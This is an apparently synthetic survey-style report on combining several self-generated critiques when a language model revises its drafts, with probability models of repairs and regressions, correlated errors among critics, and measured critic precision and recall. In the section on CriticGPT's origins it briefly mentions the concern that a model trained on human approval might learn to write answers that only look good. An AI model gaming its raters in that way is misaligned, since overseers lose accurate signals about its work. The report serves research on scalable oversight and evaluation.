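# When combining many self-generated critiques improves a language model's revisions, and when it makes them worse

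## Critiques, revisions and the ways of combining them

After writing an answer, a language model can list what is wrong with it and write a new version. Researchers call this self-correction or self-refinement, and it needs no human reader or second model. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and refinement. This report calls the initial response the draft, each piece of feedback a critique, and the rewritten text the revision. The critic is the model call that writes a critique, and the reviser is the call that rewrites the draft. A critique is self-generated when the same model wrote the draft.

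The loop can include more than one critique. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so repeated requests for a critique of the same draft yield different texts. Aggregation is any rule that turns these critiques into what the reviser reads, or uses them to choose among revisions.

### A draft with two faults

Suppose a user asks for a short paragraph on the Suez Canal that gives the year it opened, the person who led the project and the reason it mattered to shipping. The model writes this draft:

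> The Suez Canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. It opened in 1896, after ten years of digging. Ships sailing from Europe to Asia no longer had to go around Africa.

The draft has two real faults. The canal opened in 1869, and the paragraph names nobody. The same model now writes three critiques.

- Critique A: The year should be 1869. The last sentence wanders away from the canal, so cut it.
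- Critique B: 1896 is wrong; the canal opened in 1869. The last sentence is the most useful one and should be longer.
- Critique C: The user asked who led the project. Add Ferdinand de Lesseps.

Critiques A and B make the same point about the year but disagree about the last sentence. Only C mentions that Lesseps's name is missing. A's objection to the last sentence is a false fault, meaning a fault the draft does not have, because that sentence answers the user's question about shipping. Cutting it would be a regression, meaning a change that spoils something right. Correcting the year or adding Lesseps's name would be a repair.

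### Five forms of aggregation

The simplest method is to paste all three critiques into the reviser's prompt. The reviser then receives both real faults, but it also has to resolve the disagreement over the last sentence on its own. *MAF* (Nathani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mostly works this way. Separate critics look for missing steps, redundancy, factual errors and other problems, and the system joins their comments end to end before a single revision. Smaller open models such as LLaMA and Vicuna often failed to follow the feedback, so Nathani and colleagues passed on only the parts that pointed to a problem.

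A further model call can instead merge the critiques into one list, which requires deciding when two comments describe the same fault. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026), a system that helps researchers answer peer reviewers, has explicit rules for this. If two reviewers ask in different words why the authors chose a loss function, it counts one point. It counts requests for comparisons with two different baselines as two points, because each needs its own experiment. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) has GPT-4 consolidate comments that cite the same sentence. On the Suez draft, that rule would bring "cut it" and "make it longer" together, and the merging call would at least have to detect the conflict.

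A system can also filter critiques by agreement, keeping only the points that at least two of them make. The Suez reviser then receives one instruction, to fix the year. The filter removes the bad advice about the last sentence, but also the comment about the missing name. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial system with such a filter. Several reviewer calls comment on a change to C++ code, and a "meta-reviewer" call merges the comments that several of them made and deletes those that only one made.

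Another option is to score the critiques and give the reviser only the best one. This is a form of best-of-N, which means producing N candidates and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, with the model itself estimating how helpful each critique was. The method would work well if one critique were complete and the rest added nothing useful. In the Suez case, it leaves at least one fault uncorrected because none of the three critiques covers both.

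Finally, the system can revise once per critique and choose among the finished revisions. The revision from A has the right year but lacks the last sentence, while the revision from C includes Lesseps but still has 1896. A judge compares the revised paragraphs, so the damage from a bad critique is visible, but the system has to generate three revisions and then judge them. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) uses this approach in a "repair tree", in which each failing program branches into several feedback texts and each feedback text into several repaired programs. Tests then check the programs. Prose has no such tests, and the judge is usually another model call, which can also make errors.

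Majority voting and debate also spend many model calls on one question, but they work on whole answers.

A, B and C are parallel critiques, three readings of one draft. In a sequential arrangement, the model revises after the first critique and then criticises the new version. The later critic no longer has to report the wrong year and may find something else, but it also works from a draft that contains any errors the first revision introduced. Nathani and colleagues revise immediately, which they call "eager" refinement, when a comment is likely to clash with others. Their example is renaming a variable, because the other comments may refer to the old name. Sequential revision did worse in *ReFeed* (2025), where Llama-3.1-8B revised summaries using feedback on several dimensions of quality. Acting on all the feedback in one prompt gave better composite scores than taking the dimensions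 in turn. Some systems combine parallel and sequential critiques. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) checks each solution to a programming problem with several independent calls, has the model refine it, repeats this for a number of rounds and scores solutions by their count of positive verdicts.

### Where the idea came from

OpenAI began working on critiques out of concern that, because people miss flaws when they check a model's output, a model trained on their approval might learn to write answers that only look good. Saunders and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on human-written examples of several linked tasks: summarising one aspect of a text, judging whether a summary has flaws, critiquing it, judging whether a critique is helpful, and rewriting the summary in response. In one example, the summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique is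 that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary places the kingdom in Minecraft.

In the experiment with people, the model wrote eight critiques of each summary, and readers saw them with duplicates removed, ranked by the model's own helpfulness score. With this help, readers found about 50% more flaws. When a person had planted a flaw in a summary and tried to hide it, assisted readers found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% without assistance. The people who planted the flaws judged about the same share of readers' critiques valid (71% against 73%), so readers seem to have coped with the bad critiques among the eight.

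The model reviser received a single critique, the best of N, rather than such a list. Revisions written with a critique beat those written without one only when the critique was selected this way. A larger N seemed to help, although the results were noisy. Small models gained little or nothing from revising. Saunders and colleagues also cautioned that writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed a better use of computation.

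A year later, *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) dropped the special training and used one off-the-shelf model to draft, criticise and revise, guided only by a few worked examples in each prompt. The feedback is meant to name a phrase to change and a concrete way to change it. The critiques are sequential, and the reviser sees every earlier draft and critique as well as the latest ones. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback indicates that the output needs no more work.

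Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. With GPT-4, it raised the score from 15 to 45 on a task that required sentences containing 20 to 30 given concepts, and it raised the share of programs the model sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%. It changed almost nothing on mathematics. The first round brought most of the benefit. On the concept task, the average score across the three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, then to 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three. When the model invented acronyms, a round sometimes improved one quality and worsened another, so the system scored each quality separately to select a balanced version.

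Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases from code and mathematics in which the loop had failed. The feedback was at fault in most of them. It put the error in the wrong place in 33% and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6%. A loop that allows many critiques may also produce very few. *ATLAS* (2026) ran Self-Refine as a baseline with a critic that could end the loop, and found that the critic accepted the first draft on most questions.

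### Why more feedback might help

Two ideas underlie the hope that many critiques will work better than one. The first, as Saunders and colleagues put it, is that "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them." Checking a filled-in crossword takes less skill than solving it, and a model might likewise detect faults in a text that it could not have avoided when writing it. Their results partly supported this. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the models also seemed able to detect flaws that they left out of their critiques, and this gap did not clearly shrink as model size increased.

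Kamoi and colleagues, who surveyed work up to May 2024, reached a more negative conclusion. They found no study in which a model reliably improved its own best answer on general tasks when it was only prompted for feedback. The exceptions were unusually favourable tasks, such as those whose answers break into parts that the model can check one by one. They concluded that the bottleneck is writing the feedback, which is consistent with the failures of Self-Refine. The models in that survey are now several generations old, so its findings are better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of what current models can do.

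The second idea is that reading something several times reveals more problems than reading it once. Code review offers a direct test because human reviewers have recorded what needed changing. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, had models review 1,000 real code changes from open-source projects. When they ran one model five times, only 27 of the changes that humans had requested turned up in every run. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash review each code change ten times and merge the reports into one. The merged report found 30.4% of the requested changes, compared with 13.9% for a single review.

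However, the published scores imply that about 17% of the merged report's comments matched something a human had asked for, the same as for a single review. Lu and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off when they increased the number of reviewer calls from one to three, all using Llama 3.1 405B. With each of the four ways they presented the code, the system caught more of the bugs that had cost the company money. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 45 cases, which would make the gain two to four bugs. The false alarm rate also rose with all four, in one case from 78% to 89%.

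### Scoring a revision

How much a revision appears to improve an answer depends on how improvement is measured. On mathematics or multiple-choice questions, researchers count right answers before and after revision. For reports and essays, they often use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and measure the share covered. When there are no right answers or rubric to check against, people or a judge model choose between the two versions. Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and found that it tracked human preferences fairly well, with figures of 68% to 82% depending on the task.

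All of these can hide what the revision did. If ten answers improve and ten get worse, accuracy stays the same. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, illustrates this with a result from Huang and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly before it reviewed its own work and 183 afterwards. It could have reached that total by repairing none of its nine wrong answers and spoiling eight right ones, or by repairing all nine and spoiling seventeen.

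The remedy is to follow each answer through the revision and count repairs and regressions apart. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, c the share of wrong drafts that the revision repairs, and r the share of right drafts that it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × r

This follows from counting the answers, so it holds exactly for any set of them. Revision raises accuracy only if the repair rate c is larger than r × p / (1 − p), where r is the regression rate and p is the share of drafts that are right. When 75% of the drafts are right, the repair rate must exceed three times the regression rate. At 95% it must exceed nineteen times the regression rate, so if the reviser spoils more than one right answer in nineteen, accuracy falls even if it corrects every wrong one. A strong model therefore has less to gain from revising, and more to lose, than a weak one with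 the same two rates.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tracked these transitions in 29 open models that revised their answers once without outside help. Two of the rows below show its results on school mathematics (GSM8K) and yes/no reading questions (BoolQ). The other two come from *BiVerify* (2026), a method that has a model check its mathematics both forwards and backwards.

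| Revision | Drafts right | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 17% | 381 (35%) | 44 (19%) | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89% | 122 (35%) | 159 (5%) | −1.1 points |
| Forward check only (*BiVerify*) | 46% | 210 (32%) | 22 (4%) | +15.8 points |
| Both checks (*BiVerify*) | 46% | 261 (40%) | 22 (4%) | +20.1 points |

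The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one made a much smaller share of its right answers wrong, but it still lost accuracy because it had so many right answers to begin with. In the *BiVerify* rows, adding a second source of criticism led to 51 more corrections and no additional regressions.

Rubrics allow the same split. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured an incorporation rate, the share of requested points that the revision fully covers, and a break rate, the share of already covered points that the revision covers less well. They tested five research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports. When given a comment on one missing point, the agents addressed it more than 90% of the time, but they damaged 24% to 39% of what the report had already covered. When told only to reflect on the report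 and revise it, the agents had a lower break rate (8.5% to 20.5%), and only one of the five clearly gained coverage.

When free prose has no rubric, human readers do the counting. In *RINI* (2026), five annotators compared 1,080 research proposals with their revisions, without knowing which method had produced each revision. A repair counted as successful only if it solved a real problem with the proposal's stated contribution, introduced no new error there and kept the useful content. By that standard, a revision of the Suez paragraph that gave the right year but dropped the last sentence would fail.

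## What simple probability models predict about adding critiques

As the reviser reads more critiques, repairs and regressions increase at different rates. In an invented example, a draft has 4 real faults, and each critique reports each of them with probability 0.4. Each critique may also report any of 10 false faults, each with probability 0.05. The reviser repairs 90% of the real faults reported to it, and each repair adds 1 point. It acts on every false fault reported to it, and each of those changes subtracts 1 point.

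If the critiques are independent, all n of them miss a given real fault with probability 0.6^n, so at least one reports it with probability 1 − 0.6^n. The same reasoning gives 1 − 0.95^n for a false fault. When the reviser receives every report, the expected result is:

net gain = 3.6 × (1 − 0.6^n) − 10 × (1 − 0.95^n)

where 3.6 is the 4 real faults times the 90% repair rate.

| Critiques | Gained from repairs | Lost to false faults | Net gain |
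|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.32 | 2.26 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 3.37 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 3.56 | 3.70 | −0.13 |
| 20 | 3.60 | 6.42 | −2.82 |

In this model, every critique is equally good, but adding more eventually makes the revision worse because the real faults run out. The first three critiques together report 78% of the real faults but only 14% of the false ones, so a fourth has few real faults left to add and many false ones. It adds 0.31 points of repairs and 0.43 points of damage. With enough critiques, the reviser makes all ten false changes and the draft ends up 6.4 points worse than it started.

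The best number of critiques depends heavily on how often critiques report false faults. If a critique reported each false fault with probability 0.02 instead of 0.05, the best number would be four or five. At 0.15, even a single critique would make the draft slightly worse. A more sceptical reviser would also help. If it rejected half of the false faults, the peak would move to four critiques and rise to about 2.2 points.

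### Requiring agreement between critiques

Suppose the reviser receives only the faults that at least two of five critiques report. A real fault passes this filter with probability 0.663 and a false one with probability 0.0226, so the net gain is 3.6 × 0.663 − 10 × 0.0226, or about 2.16. That is twice the gain from the same five critiques without a filter, and well above the best unfiltered result.

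Stricter filters do worse. Requiring three reports out of five gives a gain of 1.13 points and requiring four gives 0.31, because the two-report rule already removes nearly all the false faults, so stricter rules mostly discard real ones. Requiring a majority is therefore a poor default, since a useful critique can still miss any particular fault more than half the time. With ten critiques, the best rule is three reports, which gives 2.88 points. As the number of critiques grows, the gain approaches the full 3.6 points if the filter requires any fixed share of reports between 5% and 40%, but falls to zero if it requires more than half.

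The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, proved that for committees that accept or reject proposals, the best threshold never falls as wrong acceptances become more harmful. This suggests that a reviser should require more agreement among critiques to delete a paragraph than to fix a comma. They tested such rules on 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which judged claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Setting the threshold according to the harm from each mistake, instead of always using a majority, cut a scaled measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50. Also allowing for correlated errors reduced it only a little further, to 50.77.

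The filter stops working when the model repeatedly reports the same false fault. Suppose the draft correctly contradicts a popular misconception, and the model objects in 80% of its critiques. That false fault passes the two-of-five filter 99% of the time. One such fault among the ten reduces the net gain from 2.16 to 1.19 points, and three push it below zero. Raising the threshold to three hardly helps, because the persistent false fault still passes 94% of the time, while a real one passes only 32% of the time. Requiring all five critiques to agree is even worse. With four ordinary real faults and one persistent false one, a fault that all five report is false about 89% of the time.

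### The jury theorem and shared errors

The case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns groups deciding between two options. If members vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and nine produce one 90% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that the original theorem also assumes members are equally competent and cast exactly one vote each, and warns that correlated errors can reverse the majority's advantage.

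The persistent false fault breaks independence in this way. If nine false faults each have a 5% chance of appearing in a critique and a tenth has an 80% chance, a false fault appears in 12.5% of critiques on average. But once one critique has reported a false fault, a second critique reports the same one 53% of the time. Agreement between critiques is therefore much weaker evidence that a fault is real than it would be if the critiques were independent.

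There is a simple way to express the loss. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the variance of an average of N votes when any two of them have correlation ρ. With independent votes, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. With correlated votes, it stops at p(1 − p)ρ, where p is the chance that one vote is right. The same calculation gives an effective number of votes:

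effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not have raised that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates as the panel's members would have reached about 94%. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers.

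All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. A simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that even a small correlation makes unanimous errors much more common. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are all wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2, they are all wrong about once in 2,000, and with 0.5, about once in 66.

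Kohli's judges were at least different models. Self-generated critiques come from one model, and the evidence on repeated votes by one model is worse. Li and Hai had each model judge every item three times with random sampling. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores that, in their analysis, determine each yes or no. Its median was 1.00 and its mean 0.84, and taking the majority of three votes reduced the loss by only 0.001. They also derived the error that remains when the committee is infinitely large:

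remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is now the correlation of the hidden scores. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.84 means that unlimited voting lowers the error rate from 20% to about 18%.

However, these were votes on a fixed question, while a critique is an open-ended list. Two critiques can mention different points even when the model would give the same verdict on each point if asked directly, so critiques may overlap less than verdicts do. The code reviews that Zeng and colleagues collected seem to fall between the two extremes. If every requested change had the same independent chance of being found in each review, ten reviews would together have found about 78% of the changes, but the merged report of ten included only 30.4%. The merging call may have dropped some good comments, but the shortfall is large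 enough to suggest that the reviews kept finding the same easy changes.

That is a problem for the assumption that all real faults are equally easy to find. Suppose that, in the illustration, a critique reports each of two real faults 80% of the time and never reports the other two. The average detection rate is still 0.4, and the first critique still adds 0.94 points. But because the first critique has already found most of the faults the model can find, a second now lowers the net gain to 0.75, and the peak moves from three critiques to one.

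*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found direct evidence that models have such blind spots. Models often left errors in their own output uncorrected but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. The average blind-spot rate across 14 models was 64.5%. Appending the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, so the models were already able to correct many of the errors they had left alone. A new prompt may therefore catch errors that more samples from the old prompt would keep missing.

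*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyzes systems in which a cheap checker decides which answers need a better model. It separates errors the checker can detect from those it cannot. Each round of correction removes a fraction of the detectable errors, so the total error rate falls towards a floor set by the undetectable ones. Training on the corrected answers may lower this floor slightly if the improvement carries over, but retraining on answers the checker wrongly accepted works against this. The analysis assumes that the checker's blind spots never change, which the paper calls its least realistic assumption. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in statistical terms, stating that extra sampling can reduce random variation but leave a shared systematic error unchanged.

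### Repeated revision

Sequential critiques need a different model, because each critique sees a new draft. Let A be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision, b the share of right answers that the round spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. (The earlier formula for the change in accuracy called the first two p and r.) The right answers after the round are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that were repaired:

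A' = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)c

Accuracy stops changing when the share of answers that revision makes wrong, Ab, equals the share it corrects, (1 − A)c. This happens at A = c / (b + c), which is 0.8 when c = 0.2 and b = 0.05. With these values, a model that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.575 after one round and 0.631 after two, while one that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.875 and then to 0.856. Each round multiplies the distance from this level by 1 − b − c, here 0.75, so most of the change comes early.

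Voting over finished revisions changes the resting point. Suppose the model revises the same draft three times in parallel, with the same rates as before, and the system keeps the majority answer. If the revisions are independent, at least two of them will spoil a right draft 0.7% of the time and repair a wrong one 10.4% of the time. Voting roughly halves the repairs but removes most of the regressions, so the resting point rises from 0.80 to 0.93, and the model that started at 0.9 now improves. Correlated revisions would shrink this benefit, just as correlated critiques do.

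*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, but its revisions start from different drafts. A small open model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and takes each through four rounds of self-critique and correction, and the system then picks the most common final answer. Individual corrections were noisy, but voting suppressed isolated regressions. Accuracy did not approach a limit smoothly as rounds were added, although the equation suggests it would. On a set of 40 competition problems, Ministral-8B with eight solutions scored 45.0% with two rounds, 35.0% with three and 42.5% with four. The drop at three rounds is only four problems, so it may well be chance.

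### How well the repair-regression equation fits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues published this equation with different symbols in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). They took the two rates from their group's earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which calls 1 − b the confidence level and c the critique score. To test the equation, they estimated both rates from a single round, predicted the accuracy over five rounds and plotted the prediction against the measured accuracy. They ran only some of the 64 possible combinations of eight models, from Llama3-8B to GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets.

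The curves matched closely, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. In another test, they artificially set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0% to 100%, and it converged to the same level each time. They also reproduced the case where accuracy falls. With the prompt "Are you sure?", accuracy on school mathematics declined towards a limit below its starting point. They conclude that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning self-correction without outside feedback. That seems too strong, because the limit depends on the model, task and prompt, and they themselves suggest trying different prompts to find one with a higher limit.

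Their set-up also made the equation more likely to fit. The prompt only asked the question again, so the model wrote no critique. In each round the model saw only its latest answer, which makes the process memoryless by design. Self-Refine, by contrast, gives the model the whole history when it revises.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, applied an equivalent model to seven newer systems and three datasets. Their rule for when to keep revising is the break-even condition given earlier, which holds only while accuracy is below the resting point. Only models with a regression rate below about 0.5% avoided a loss from self-correction: o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 lost accuracy. Even a low regression rate matters when accuracy is high. By the equation, a model that is right 95% of the time and spoils 0.5% of its right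 answers must repair 9.5% of its wrong ones to break even. In the most persuasive test, Liu and Meng prompted GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first, which cut its regression rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

If revision never breaks a correct answer (b = 0), any positive repair rate eventually takes accuracy to 100%. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by stopping revision as soon as an answer was right, which requires knowing the right answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that, without such a check, existing self-correction systems can break more answers than they fix.

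The assumption that c, the repair rate, stays constant is the most likely to fail. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, and each round it repairs 40% of the ones it can fix, but it can never fix 50 of them. The first round repairs 20 of the 100. The second repairs 12 of the remaining 80, or 15%, and the third about 7 of 68, or 11%. The repair rate falls because a smaller share of the remaining wrong answers can be fixed. Yang and colleagues plotted both rates for Llama3-8B and found them nearly constant from round to round, so the effect was small there.

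In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and almost none after that. At a constant 20% per round, it would have corrected about half of them after three rounds, ignoring regressions. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving and reached 68% and 61% after the third round. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and slips are easier to fix than a wrong approach. If that is right, a repair rate measured on a weak model will overestimate how much a strong model can repair.

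The equation also treats an answer that the model has just repaired like one that was right from the start. *BiVerify* tracked answers through several correction events. Of the 288 wrong answers that became right at some point, 248 stayed right, 13 went wrong again but recovered, and 27 (9.4%) were wrong at the end.

Reitich tested whether rates measured on one set of problems predict results on another. Mistral solved arithmetic problems again after reading a worked solution by Llama 3.2, so the test did not involve self-critique. When both sets had the same mix of difficulties, a single pair of rates predicted the final accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points. When the new set contained only one level of difficulty, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. In another test, on pairs of linear equations, multiplying the rates of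 two different steps predicted the final accuracy with an error of 12 points, which fell to 2 with separate rates for each type of problem.

Both probability models assume that the reviser's reliability does not depend on how much it reads. The fault-counting model, for instance, assumes it repairs 90% of the reported faults whether it receives one comment or thirty, although the chance of following every item on a list falls as the list grows. In another of Reitich's experiments, which is more relevant to adding critiques, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them (8%) when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 (28%) when the prompt also contained helper material written by Mistral. The instructions, programs and tests were the same in both conditions, so the added text more than tripled the share of programs it broke. The material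 came from another model and was not a critique, so the size of the effect may not carry over to self-generated critiques.

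## Measurements of model critiques: missed faults, false faults and overlap

The illustration in the previous section assumed that a critique reports each real fault with probability 0.4 and each false one with probability 0.05. The corresponding measurements are recall, the share of a draft's real faults that a critique reports, and precision, the share of the critique's points that are correct. Critique A of the Suez draft makes one correct point (the year) and one wrong one (the last sentence), so its precision is 50%. The draft has two real faults, so its recall is also 50%. Critique C, which only asks for Lesseps's name, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

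*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) turned these definitions into a scoring procedure. GPT-4 splits a critique into the smallest statements that make sense on their own and checks whether each is true, which gives the precision. For recall, it checks how many of a reference critique's statements the critique covers. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. GPT-4's verdicts on single statements matched human labels 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as another person's did. However, GPT-4 also wrote the reference critiques, so a fault that it overlooked does not lower any critique's recall.

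### CriticGPT and the cost of longer critiques

One way around that problem is to plant faults in the draft. OpenAI did this when it trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

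The evaluation used both inserted bugs and natural ones, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already caught. Inserted bugs were usually more severe and harder to find, since someone had already spotted the natural ones, but they were not typical of the errors models make, as natural bugs were. Raters scored each critique on whether it caught the known bug, whether it was comprehensive (left out no clear and severe problem) and whether it contained hallucinated bugs or nitpicks.

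CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. But the models also reported far more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than people did. CriticGPT reported fewer of these than ChatGPT, which is closer to ordinary self-critique because it had no special training as a critic. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer hallucinations.

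Critiques that made more points were more likely to catch the bug and also more likely to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues built a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, to control this trade-off:

1. Force the critic to begin by quoting a passage of the code, and sample four continuations that comment on it.
2. Keep the two that the reward model scores highest, and force each to quote and comment on another passage.
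3. Repeat until there have been four rounds, which yields 28 candidate critiques of different lengths.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest value of reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

A larger bonus selects longer critiques. Critiques averaged two, three, four and five quoted passages at the four settings tested, and the longer ones were more comprehensive but contained more spurious claims. The paper does not identify the best setting for training a model on people's corrected ratings: "we do not currently know what balance is optimal". Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which was too expensive.

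McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. About three in four of those reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

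### Recall and precision in newer models

Newer critics are often right but still miss most faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time, so some apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

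The team then built an automatic benchmark that measures how many of the important points made by human reviewers a model also raises. Twelve models, each allowed up to five points per paper, found between 14% and 39% of them. Raising the limit to fifteen points increased GPT-5.4's recall from 27% to 42%, while its precision stayed at about 95%. This is a better tradeoff than CriticGPT achieved with longer critiques, but the tradeoff seems to depend on the system. A different review platform running Claude Opus 4.7 made about 19 points per paper, with 58% precision and 41% recall. The same model in the team's own system, limited to five points, had 71% precision and 39% recall.

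A critique also finds a smaller share of the faults when there are more of them. In the code reviews of Zeng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38% of the requested changes when there was one, but 9% when there were five or more, though its precision did not fall. The tool averaged about 1.3 comments per code change, so it seems to have stopped after one or two points regardless of how many faults there were. The illustration in the previous section gave each fault the same chance of detection regardless of the total. If that chance falls as the number of faults rises, further critiques should be more useful on bad drafts than on good ones, provided they report different faults.

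False faults have recognisable causes. Zeng and colleagues read 100 false reports of functional bugs and attributed 48% to ignoring the surrounding code. In one, the reviewer warned that unpacking a variable could fail, although the same change had created the variable in a form that was safe to unpack. Another 16% were too vague to act on. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study most often complained that the AI reviewers objected to accepted practice in the field or demanded too much. In 37 complaints, they said an AI reviewer had called something missing that was in the paper. A reviser that acted on such a comment might add material the paper already contained.

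Measured precision depends heavily on what counts as a fault. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models to find bugs in old versions of 20 software projects, and compared the reports with the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. No model found more than 21% of these bugs, and at most 8% of any model's reports matched one. But a panel of AI judges, which agreed with a human grader 93% of the time, considered about 85% of the reports valid. Most of the reports described real bugs that nobody had fixed. For the same reason, the precision of about 17% in Zeng's code reviews probably understates how many comments were true, although a maintainer might still not want to act on them.

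### Overlap among critiques from one model

The previous section compared the ten merged code reviews of Zeng and colleagues with what independent reviews would have found. The table makes the same comparison for three other sources and includes the code reviews for reference. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra read 110 programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) did a similar test with an automatic check for hallucinations in medical answers. The third source is five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 from *PROBE*. The last column gives what independent critiques with the same recall would find if every fault were equally easy to detect.

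| Faults to find | Critiques | Found by one | Found by all together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in cardiology answers | 3 | 36–41% | 71–80% | 73–80% |
| Bugs that maintainers later fixed | 5 | 16% | 27% | 58% |
| Programs that fail hidden tests | 8 | 11% | 30% | 60% |
| Changes requested by code reviewers | 10 | 14% | 30% | 78% |

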